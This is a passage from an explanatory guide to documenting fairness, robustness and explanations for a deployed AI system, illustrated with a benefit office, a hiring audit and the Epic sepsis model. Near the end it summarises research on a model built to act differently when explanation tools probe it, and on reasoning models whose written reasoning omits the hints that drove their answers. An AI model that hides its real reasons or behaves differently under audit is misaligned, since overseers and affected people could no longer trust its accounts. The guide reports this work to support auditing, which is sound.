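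Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets and found them for most comparisons. One exception was a German test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. In a diabetes dataset where the base rates for women and men differed by 45 percentage points, they found fair selections only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. However, the researchers used the true outcomes to choose whom to select. A model has to select people without them, so a deployer can't assume that it will find one of these fair selections.

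Another proposal, in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), is to require calibrated scores and equal error rates for the decisions made from them. Both requirements can be met at once because they apply to different outputs. But doctors act on the flags, and by Chouldechova's equation the flags would still be right more often in group A.

If base rates are far apart and the tool is only moderately accurate, the deployer has to choose between fairness measures. The best basis for the choice is whom each kind of error harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. The benefit office's model also leads to a second look, but that review delays the claimant's money, so the office has good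 reason to watch false positives.

Philosophers disagree about whether such choices are needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Brian Hedden's argument that calibration within groups is the only one of these measures that fairness requires. Without it, the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that no imperfect score is calibrated for all of them.

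*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's false positive rate depends partly on how many of its members are close to the cut-off, so two groups can have different rates even if the tool treats everyone with the same risk the same way.

Others start from how an organisation treats people. Babic and Johnson King argue that an organisation should care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that it does not. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could reasonably improve it. Green and Hu doubt that a conflict between statistics is a conflict within fairness itself, and compare the idea to "mistaking the map for the territory".

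Hedden's argument is strongest for a score that a person weighs together with other evidence. It is weaker when a flag triggers a penalty automatically, because equal reliability across groups doesn't help an innocent person in the group with more false positives. In either case, the document should report all the measures, since they come from the same four counts, but set a failure threshold only for the measure that matches the worst harm. The entry should also record who made that choice.

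Organisations often don't make the choice. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 software practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Their teams documented fairness requirements inconsistently and often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. Interviews with 26 people can't show how common these habits are, but the habits appeared across roles, levels of seniority and countries.

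They also give an example of a requirement that nobody could test, which is that a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. It doesn't tell developers how to measure fairness, and a lender has to consider some financial facts. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025), by the same researchers, reviews 65 non-academic documents, such as industry reports and blog posts. It defines a fairness requirement as an explicit, context-dependent statement that somebody can verify. The benefit office's rule that the ratio of needless checks must not exceed 1.5 in any quarter meets this definition.

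### The Barcelona Activa audit

The stage at which an organisation measures fairness can matter as much as the measure it uses. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, an outside company's platform. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

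The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches the platform.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Nobody recorded the keywords, the profiles the platform left out, or the analysts' reasons. TalentClue did not share its matching rules with the agency or the auditors. Its filters included sex and age, but the agency had no record of how often analysts used them.

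Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's, well above the four-fifths threshold. The shortlisting results, however, varied with the type of job and the candidate's age.

| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
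| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for other jobs. In property and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. Galdón-Clavell characterises New York City's bias-audit law as an audit of totals alone, which would have missed these differences.

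The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would also halve the gap in percentage points, but leave the ratio between them unchanged. If there were about as many men as women each year, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Women's relative position improved, but by less than the change in percentage points suggests.

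The audit shows disparities but not their causes. The data contained nothing about qualifications, skills or experience, so the shortlisted men may have matched the vacancies better, or analysts may have favoured them. Galdón-Clavell makes no causal claim, and says the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The agency also did not systematically collect results after shortlisting, so the hiring figures, which show near parity, are less reliable than the shortlisting figures.

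Gender was missing from 24% of the records, which would leave about 378,000 entries, yet the paper reports more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, or more than 480,000 in total. It also reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU reached employers, which would be less than one person. These discrepancies don't overturn the main results, but a reader would need the underlying counts to check the figures.

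The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or somebody may have applied an age cutoff when preparing the data. The cutoff is plausible because the group is missing entirely, not just underrepresented.

Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas.ai, a company that sells audits, and the paper recommends continuous evaluation with support from outside providers. This is a reason to check the figures carefully, though the recommendation may still be right. The table shows that the totals hid differences, which is a strong reason to measure each stage separately, but the case for blaming the platform is weak.

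### Small groups and intersections

The lowest shortlisting ratio in the audit was for one of the smallest groups. Analysts shortlisted 10 of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates (3.51%) and 11.89% of those for men, a ratio of 0.295. A few different decisions about the non-binary candidates would have changed the ratio considerably.

The Wilson interval suits small counts like this better than the usual "plus or minus" formula. Its limits are:

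(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 10 ÷ 285, or 0.0351, n = 285, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula becomes (0.0418 ± 0.0224) ÷ 1.0135, which gives 1.9% to 6.3%. Dividing both limits by the men's rate, which is almost exact because it is based on so many entries, gives a ratio between 0.16 and 0.53. The data therefore support the claim that analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates much less often than men, but not that the rate was "less than a third" of the men's.

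Even this range may be too narrow, because the formula treats the entries as independent, but one person can have several. If each person had five entries with the same result, there would be only 57 separate cases, two of them successful, and the interval would run from 1% to 12%, just reaching the men's rate. An organisation should therefore count people as well as entries.

The paper also reports that no non-binary candidate reached an employer. This is much weaker evidence than the shortlisting figure, because only 0.518% of Spanish candidates' entries got that far, and a group of 285 with the same chance would have no successes 23% of the time.

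Combining characteristics quickly makes groups small. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so the benefit office's 600 checks a quarter would average ten for each. An 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in mid-salary jobs would require about 3,000 independent entries from each group. Combining characteristics can also worsen the conflict between measures, because, as Bell and colleagues prove, the widest difference in base rates between combined groups, such as older women and younger men, is at least as wide as the difference between women and men as a whole.

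Leaving out small groups would hide the people most likely to be overlooked, as the General Motors case showed. The office could choose in advance a few combinations of characteristics that claimants or caseworkers have raised concerns about, and add up the results over a year or more. For groups that are still too small, it should publish the count and interval if this won't identify anyone. It should also read the individual files and ask the people concerned what happened, because even ten badly handled files can reveal a problem that a ratio could not establish.

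### When group membership is missing

An organisation can't compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. The most direct solution is to ask people. They can describe themselves more accurately than anyone can guess, but some will refuse because they fear the answer will count against them. The organisation can reduce this fear by making the question voluntary, explaining its purpose, and keeping the answers from whoever makes the decision.

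Missing answers make the sample smaller. If only half of the benefit office's claimants answered, the interval for its ratio of 1.2 would widen to between 0.92 and 1.58, which includes the threshold for failure. People who don't answer may also differ from those who do.

To see how much the second problem might matter, suppose that 24% of the women in the audit's mid-salary group had no gender recorded, and that men without a record were shortlisted at the same rate as other men. To close the gap, analysts would have had to shortlist nearly 16% of the entries from women without a record, more than twice the rate for other women. That seems unlikely, so the finding probably holds despite the missing records.

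The organisation could instead infer group membership from names, addresses or photographs. This covers everyone without a survey, but people can't easily correct a wrong guess, and may object to the guessing. One company in the ICO's audit had inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity this way. Wrong guesses also tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 10% of one group and 5% of another of equal size, and its guesses are right 80% of the time in each. The apparent rates would be 9% and 6%, giving a ratio of 0.67 instead of the true 0.5. Inference is therefore safer for finding a disparity than for ruling one out, and the organisation should test its guesses on people who have described themselves.

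A third possibility is for a trusted outside body, such as a university, to hold the information. The employer would send it coded records of decisions and receive only totals for each group. Recruiters would never see who belonged to which group, but the outside body could still suffer a data breach, and somebody would have to pay for the arrangement.

EU law restricts these options for "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, though ordinary data-protection law still applies. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A deployer like the benefit office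 could therefore use disability data to look for bias without relying on its provider.

The permission has six conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the data and protect them, for instance by replacing names with codes. It must control and document who has access, and must not pass the data to other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed them. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, before the law passed, EU data-protection bodies had recommended that such processing be strictly necessary and clearly limited.

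The ban on passing data to others makes it harder to use a trusted third party. An organisation would need legal advice on whether a contractor working on its behalf counts as another party, or whether the third party could collect the data itself on a different legal basis. Because the data must be deleted, the deployment document should preserve the counts for each group, which nobody will be able to recalculate later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. An organisation that would rather not know about bias can therefore still avoid collecting the data.

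### When corrections help and when they harm

If the figures show a disparity, a developer can retrain the model, change its data, or set a different cut-off for each group. The last option is popular because it works on a finished model. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested this option in eight evaluations, in areas including reoffending, loans, health care and education. A program chose cut-offs to bring the groups' selection rates closer together.

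The results depended partly on how unequal the rates were at the start. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where they differed by less than 5. In one agricultural lending model, the gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, which is still small.

Tiny groups explained most of the failures among the larger gaps. The reoffending test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the program compared the highest and lowest rates among all groups, however small. After Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. It helped in the remaining case once the program chose the cut-offs using records the model had not been trained on.

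This evidence is limited because it comes from stored datasets, two of the eight evaluations used the same data, and only four cases started with a small gap. It still supports checking the size of a disparity before correcting it, and then testing the correction on new records with enough people in each group. It doesn't establish 20 points or five points as general thresholds.

The loan results show why the document should record rates before and after a correction. One model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, close to equality, by raising the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Some of the increase may have occurred because the program also weighed the two kinds of error differently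 from the original model. Either way, the improved ratio did not help poorer borrowers, because the model flagged far more of them than before.

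## Recording robustness

The benefit office's fairness figures describe past claims, and next year's claims may differ. A robustness entry should therefore state the conditions in which the system was tested, the conditions in which it will be used, how much worse it is likely to perform in use, and who will be harmed as a result.

Suppose the office also uses software that reads claimants' payslips and bank statements and works out their monthly income. The software is right for 95% of claimants with one regular wage, but for only 60% of those with unusual incomes, such as people with several casual jobs. If u is the share of unusual claims, its overall accuracy is:

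0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.60 × u

Unusual claims made up 10% of the cases in the provider's test. After a large local employer closes and more people turn to casual work, the share rises to 30%.

| Per 2,000 claims | 10% unusual | 30% unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary claims | 90 | 70 |
| Errors in unusual claims | 80 | 240 |
| Overall accuracy | 91.5% | 84.5% |

The software has not changed, and all the extra errors affect people with unusual incomes. The office could not have predicted these errors from the average test score, because software that was right for 91.5% of both kinds of claim would have had the same score and stayed just as accurate when the mix changed. The document should therefore give a result for each condition, along with how common that condition was in the test and how common it is now.

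Results by condition also help to explain differences between groups. If 30% of disabled claimants have unusual incomes, compared with 8% of other claimants, the software will be right for 84.5% of disabled claimants and 92.2% of the others, even if it treats identical claims the same way. In that case, the remedy is to improve how it reads unusual incomes. But it might also read those incomes less accurately for disabled people, perhaps because it mistakes a disability payment for wages. The office can discover this only by comparing the groups' results within each condition.

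Rare conditions need larger samples. A random sample of 500 claims would contain only about 50 unusual ones, and if the software got 30 of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on unusual claims would run from 46% to 72%. The office could instead test 250 claims of each kind, which at the same accuracy would narrow that interval to 54% to 66%. It could then use the formula to calculate the overall accuracy for any mix.

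### How conditions change

The formula works only if the software's accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same. That may be true when the mix of claims changes, but other changes can alter the 95% and 60% figures.

| What changes | Example at the benefit office | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More claimants have several jobs | Share of each kind of case in the test and in current use |
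| Relation between inputs and the right answer | A new rule exempts tips, so the same payslip now means a lower income | Date of the ground truth and the rules behind it |
| Users | New caseworkers accept the software's figure without opening the documents | Who uses the output, their training, and how often they overrule it |
| Deliberate manipulation | A claimant edits a payslip to hide some earnings | Which tricks somebody tried, and which ones worked |
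| The system itself | The provider replaces the model | Version, date, and results of repeat tests |

The first two rows of the table are forms of distribution shift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) calls them dataset drift and concept drift. A new laboratory instrument that gives different readings causes dataset drift, while new treatment guidelines can cause concept drift. An organisation can often notice dataset drift by counting its cases, but it needs recent outcome data to find concept drift.

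Manipulation is different because somebody chooses the inputs that the system handles worst. A trick that appears in one old claim in a thousand may become common once people share it online, so its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency. The threat can also come from inside the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

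### The Epic sepsis model

A model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients is a well-documented example of performance varying with conditions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

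Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic and the university's researchers had measured different things. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered "imprecise".

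Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

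Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the same patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, although more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

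The researchers set each site's cut-off to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. They excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score in such cases. The last column of the table applies the 60% to all sepsis cases, including the excluded ones.

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
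|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

A manager who read only "catches 60% of cases" would expect too much, even though an alert might have come too late to help many of the excluded patients. A hospital also cannot copy another's cut-off. Michigan would catch fewer cases at Emory's cut-off of 37 than it does at 14.

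Wong and colleagues studied the model while staff were using it, so alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large effect less likely. The study did not measure whether patients survived more often.

A model can perform well overall but less well on the patients who account for most cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained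 wrist below someone with sepsis. The AUROC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At a cut-off of 25, it caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its estimate is imprecise, but the whole 95% interval, from 24% to 49%, is below the older group's 67%. The model also falsely flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with 0.8% of the younger ones. It ranked patients by risk better in the younger group, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.75, but using the same cut-off for all ages missed most of that group's sepsis cases.

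Measured performance also depends on how people use alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each correct one. When they judged every prediction separately, it fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after one goes off. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUROC was 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

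The other two teams found higher figures for individual predictions, from 0.75 to 0.86 over four to twelve hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model, and Tuttle's team also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission. The three studies cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

### Loss over time

*Validation is not enough* distinguishes three common ways to test a clinical model: on records held back from training, on later records from the same health system, and on records from another institution. Each soundly estimates performance in conditions like those of the test, but working practices, record systems and patterns of care keep changing after launch.

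How quickly performance falls is much less clear. Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance declined in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cautions that this does not mean 91% of pathology tools will get worse. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in the sepsis model's performance over five and a half months, but that period is too short to rule out slower changes.

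Evidence from social services is thinner. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) trained and tested models on people from one cohort, with outcomes measured at the same time. The paper warns that deployed models have to predict later outcomes, so even its poor results may be optimistic. A deployer therefore has no general rate of decline to rely on, and should date every result and repeat the test rather than assume that last year's figure still holds or subtract a standard amount from it.

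### Language models: wording, language and repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to two people with the same problem because they worded it differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and other changes to standard test questions without changing the right answers. Average performance fell by up to 21%, and a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

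On multiple-choice questions, the most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because they are the worst results in each category and the researchers ran each test only once. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning, and both models now have successors. The results are a good reason to test a chatbot on real messages, with their spelling mistakes, but they can't be used to predict the loss in a particular deployment. People who write in a second language or type on a phone probably make more mistakes, so most of the loss may fall on them.

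Rewording a prompt does not always change how a model responds. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts. The study kept only rewrites in natural English, so the result does not cover messages full of typos.

Evaluators can test tone and personal details in the same way. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes patient messages rewritten to sound more unsure or more expressive, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also tests the effect of removing the patient's gender. Both compare models with human clinicians, which is useful because clinicians' judgements may also shift with a patient's tone.

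Some differences between languages also come from phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four models in English and Spanish and found that the gap between the languages shrank when scoring allowed for several phrasings of each answer. This suggests that the ordinary scores understated the models' knowledge. But that doesn't help a Spanish-speaking claimant who gets a wrong answer, so the document should still report the ordinary result for each language.

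A system can give different answers even to an identical question. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents on 500 programming tasks ten times in each set-up. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same set-up. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

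The benefit office can apply the same idea to a chatbot. If it asks a question ten times and gets eight correct answers, the chance that two of the ten answers, picked at random, are both correct is (8 × 7) ÷ (10 × 9), or 62%. The 80% average alone doesn't show how often two claimants in the same position get different advice. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, reports both the average and the worst of three runs, and the office could do the same with little extra work.

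Developers can reduce randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, but this does not guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different responses. Changing the temperature can also change performance, as with one agent in the programming study that solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. The office should therefore test its chatbot at the temperature used in deployment.

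### When the provider changes the model

The provider of an online language model can retrain it, store its numbers less precisely to save money, or edit the instructions and safety filters around it, all without telling the deployer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers' public information and services. None of the providers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one used in the provider's published safety tests.

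A model's name can also be misleading, because some names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently prefers. One DeepSeek alias covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Fixed versions are safer, but results can also depend on the service used to access the model. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have, so a test result from one may not hold for the other.

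To find unannounced changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent short hourly requests to 189 online model services for more than four months and tracked the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none involved OpenAI's 19 services. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a decline in quality, and no provider confirmed the details of a change. Even so, deployers should not assume that a service is unchanged because its provider has announced nothing.

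The deployer can still record:

- the exact name of the model, whether it is a fixed version or an alias, and which company hosts it
- its own instructions to the model, the documents and tools it supplies, and the settings, with the date of each change
- the date and results of each test, including the number of runs and the worst result
- the provider's notices, and what the contract promises about future changes

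It should also check that the contract allows testing. Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, although for five of those six this depends on a broad reading of clauses about competing products.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that deployers write down how the model may behave, test it separately for each kind of risk, and block any update that fails. In early trials, focused tests found losses that did not show in overall scores. Blocking works only if the provider lets the deployer stay on the old version. If the model changes without notice, the deployer can only repeat its tests regularly and be ready to hand the work back to caseworkers.

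### How far a test result reaches

Researchers have no agreed way to describe the range of conditions in which a test result holds. The safest description covers only the cases tested, such as "right for 60% of 250 unusual claims in this county in March". This is accurate, but a neighbouring county can learn almost nothing from it about how the system would handle its own claims.

A more useful description would name the features that determine performance. For the sepsis model, these might include how ill the patients are and whether sepsis usually begins before or after they reach hospital. A new hospital could then estimate its own results in advance. But the comparisons cover only a few hospitals, and the features tend to occur together, so nobody can yet say how much each one matters. Language models are harder still to describe this way, because people can word a question in too many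 ways to list.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system test the model locally. This avoids generalising from results elsewhere, but small hospitals may have too few cases. The two small rural hospitals in Dutta's study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, too few for reliable results by age or ward.

Until there is a better method, the writer could sort conditions into those already tested, those that seem similar enough for the result to hold, and those that need a new test before anyone uses the system. For the income software, ordinary and unusual claims from the county would count as tested, payslips from a neighbouring county might count as similar, and documents in another language would need a new test. Similarity is a matter of judgement, so the writer should record the reasons for each decision, who made it, and what result would show it was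 wrong.

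## Recording explanations and the right to contest

The benefit office's income software misreads 40% of unusual incomes. The claimant is the person most likely to notice a mistake, because she knows which jobs she did and what they paid. But she can get it corrected only if she learns what income the software calculated and from which documents, and if someone at the office is authorized to change the result. The deployment document should record whether both conditions hold.

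These conditions are the two halves of explicability. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of principles for AI. Most of the 47 principles matched the four traditional ones of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. But all six sets also called for people to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, so the paper added explicability as a fifth principle. The two halves are intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

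The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) made explicability one of the four principles in its ethics guidelines, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. The guidelines also link explicability to a requirement for transparency about "the data, the system and the business models" (quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency*).

Intelligibility and accountability need different entries.

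| Demand | What the benefit office should record |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility | The information the software uses and its sources; how an income figure leads to a refusal; the letters that claimants receive; tests of whether those letters are accurate and clear |
| Accountability | The manager who answers for refusals; the staff who can reopen a claim and change the result; what the provider must do if its software is at fault; the time limit for each step |

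A well-written explanation may still be meant for the wrong reader, misdescribe what the system did, confuse people, or leave them unable to do anything. The office should test for each problem separately.

### Choosing an explanation for each reader

A general explanation describes how a system treats everyone, and a case explanation gives the reasons for one decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "we would have paid your claim if your monthly income had been below £1,500". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

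To choose between explanations, the office can list who will read them, what each reader has to decide, and which facts each needs. A claimant deciding whether to appeal needs the income figure and the payslips it was based on. A caseworker deciding whether to trust the figure needs to know how often the software is right about that kind of income. An auditor needs the version number and enough data to repeat the calculation. An explanation that lacks a fact its reader needs is inadequate, however detailed it is.

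For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. Most of the explanation tools in use were for engineers looking for faults in their own models, not for the people the models affected. The interviews are several years old and the organisations were not a random sample, so the balance may have changed. But a deployer that sends a claimant an engineer's chart of 20 weighted inputs would repeat the mistake of serving only engineers.

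### Checking that the explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which the explanation appeared to be unfaithful. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the reasoning, the firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

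The benefit office can test whether an explanation is faithful to the software's decision by changing inputs and running the software again. If a letter gives a second job as the reason for a refusal, removing that job's wages should change the result. The office should also change details that the letter leaves out, such as the claimant's postcode. If that changes the result, the letter omitted something important. The document could record that the explanation correctly predicted the new result in, say, 188 of 200 test cases.

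Popular explanation tools work similarly, but they can be exploited. The tool LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP also uses altered cases to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The altered copies often look unlike any real case, for example by combining a low age with a long criminal record.

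LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by testing the model on altered copies of a record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a model that judged real records by race alone, but detected altered copies and judged those by an irrelevant feature. LIME then presented the irrelevant feature as the main reason for the model's decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick often worked on it too. The experiment shows why an auditor should test a model's behaviour directly and not rely on a provider's explanation tool. It does not show that ordinary explanations hide racism, because somebody has to build such a model deliberately.

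Language models present a different problem because they can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

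Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The estimated rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Estimates for the same model can therefore vary greatly with the test, and all of these models now have successors.

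*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that when hints were too complicated for a model to exploit without working through them in writing, its reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. This is reassuring for long calculations, but much less so for a benefit decision. A claimant's foreign-sounding name could affect a model's answer without any written working, so the model's reasoning might never mention the name.

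An office that uses a language model to decide claims should test the model on pairs of claims that differ only in the name or some other detail that should not matter. It should also write refusal letters from the recorded figures and rules, rather than prompting the model afterwards to explain the refusal. The office can still use a language model to put those facts into plain words, as long as somebody checks the wording against the record.

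### Checking that people understand it

A faithful letter is of little use if claimants misread it. The office could show it to 30 claimants and ask which income figure the office used, which month it covered, and what would have changed the result. These questions test understanding better than asking whether the letter was clear, because people may say yes out of politeness or without realising that they have misunderstood.

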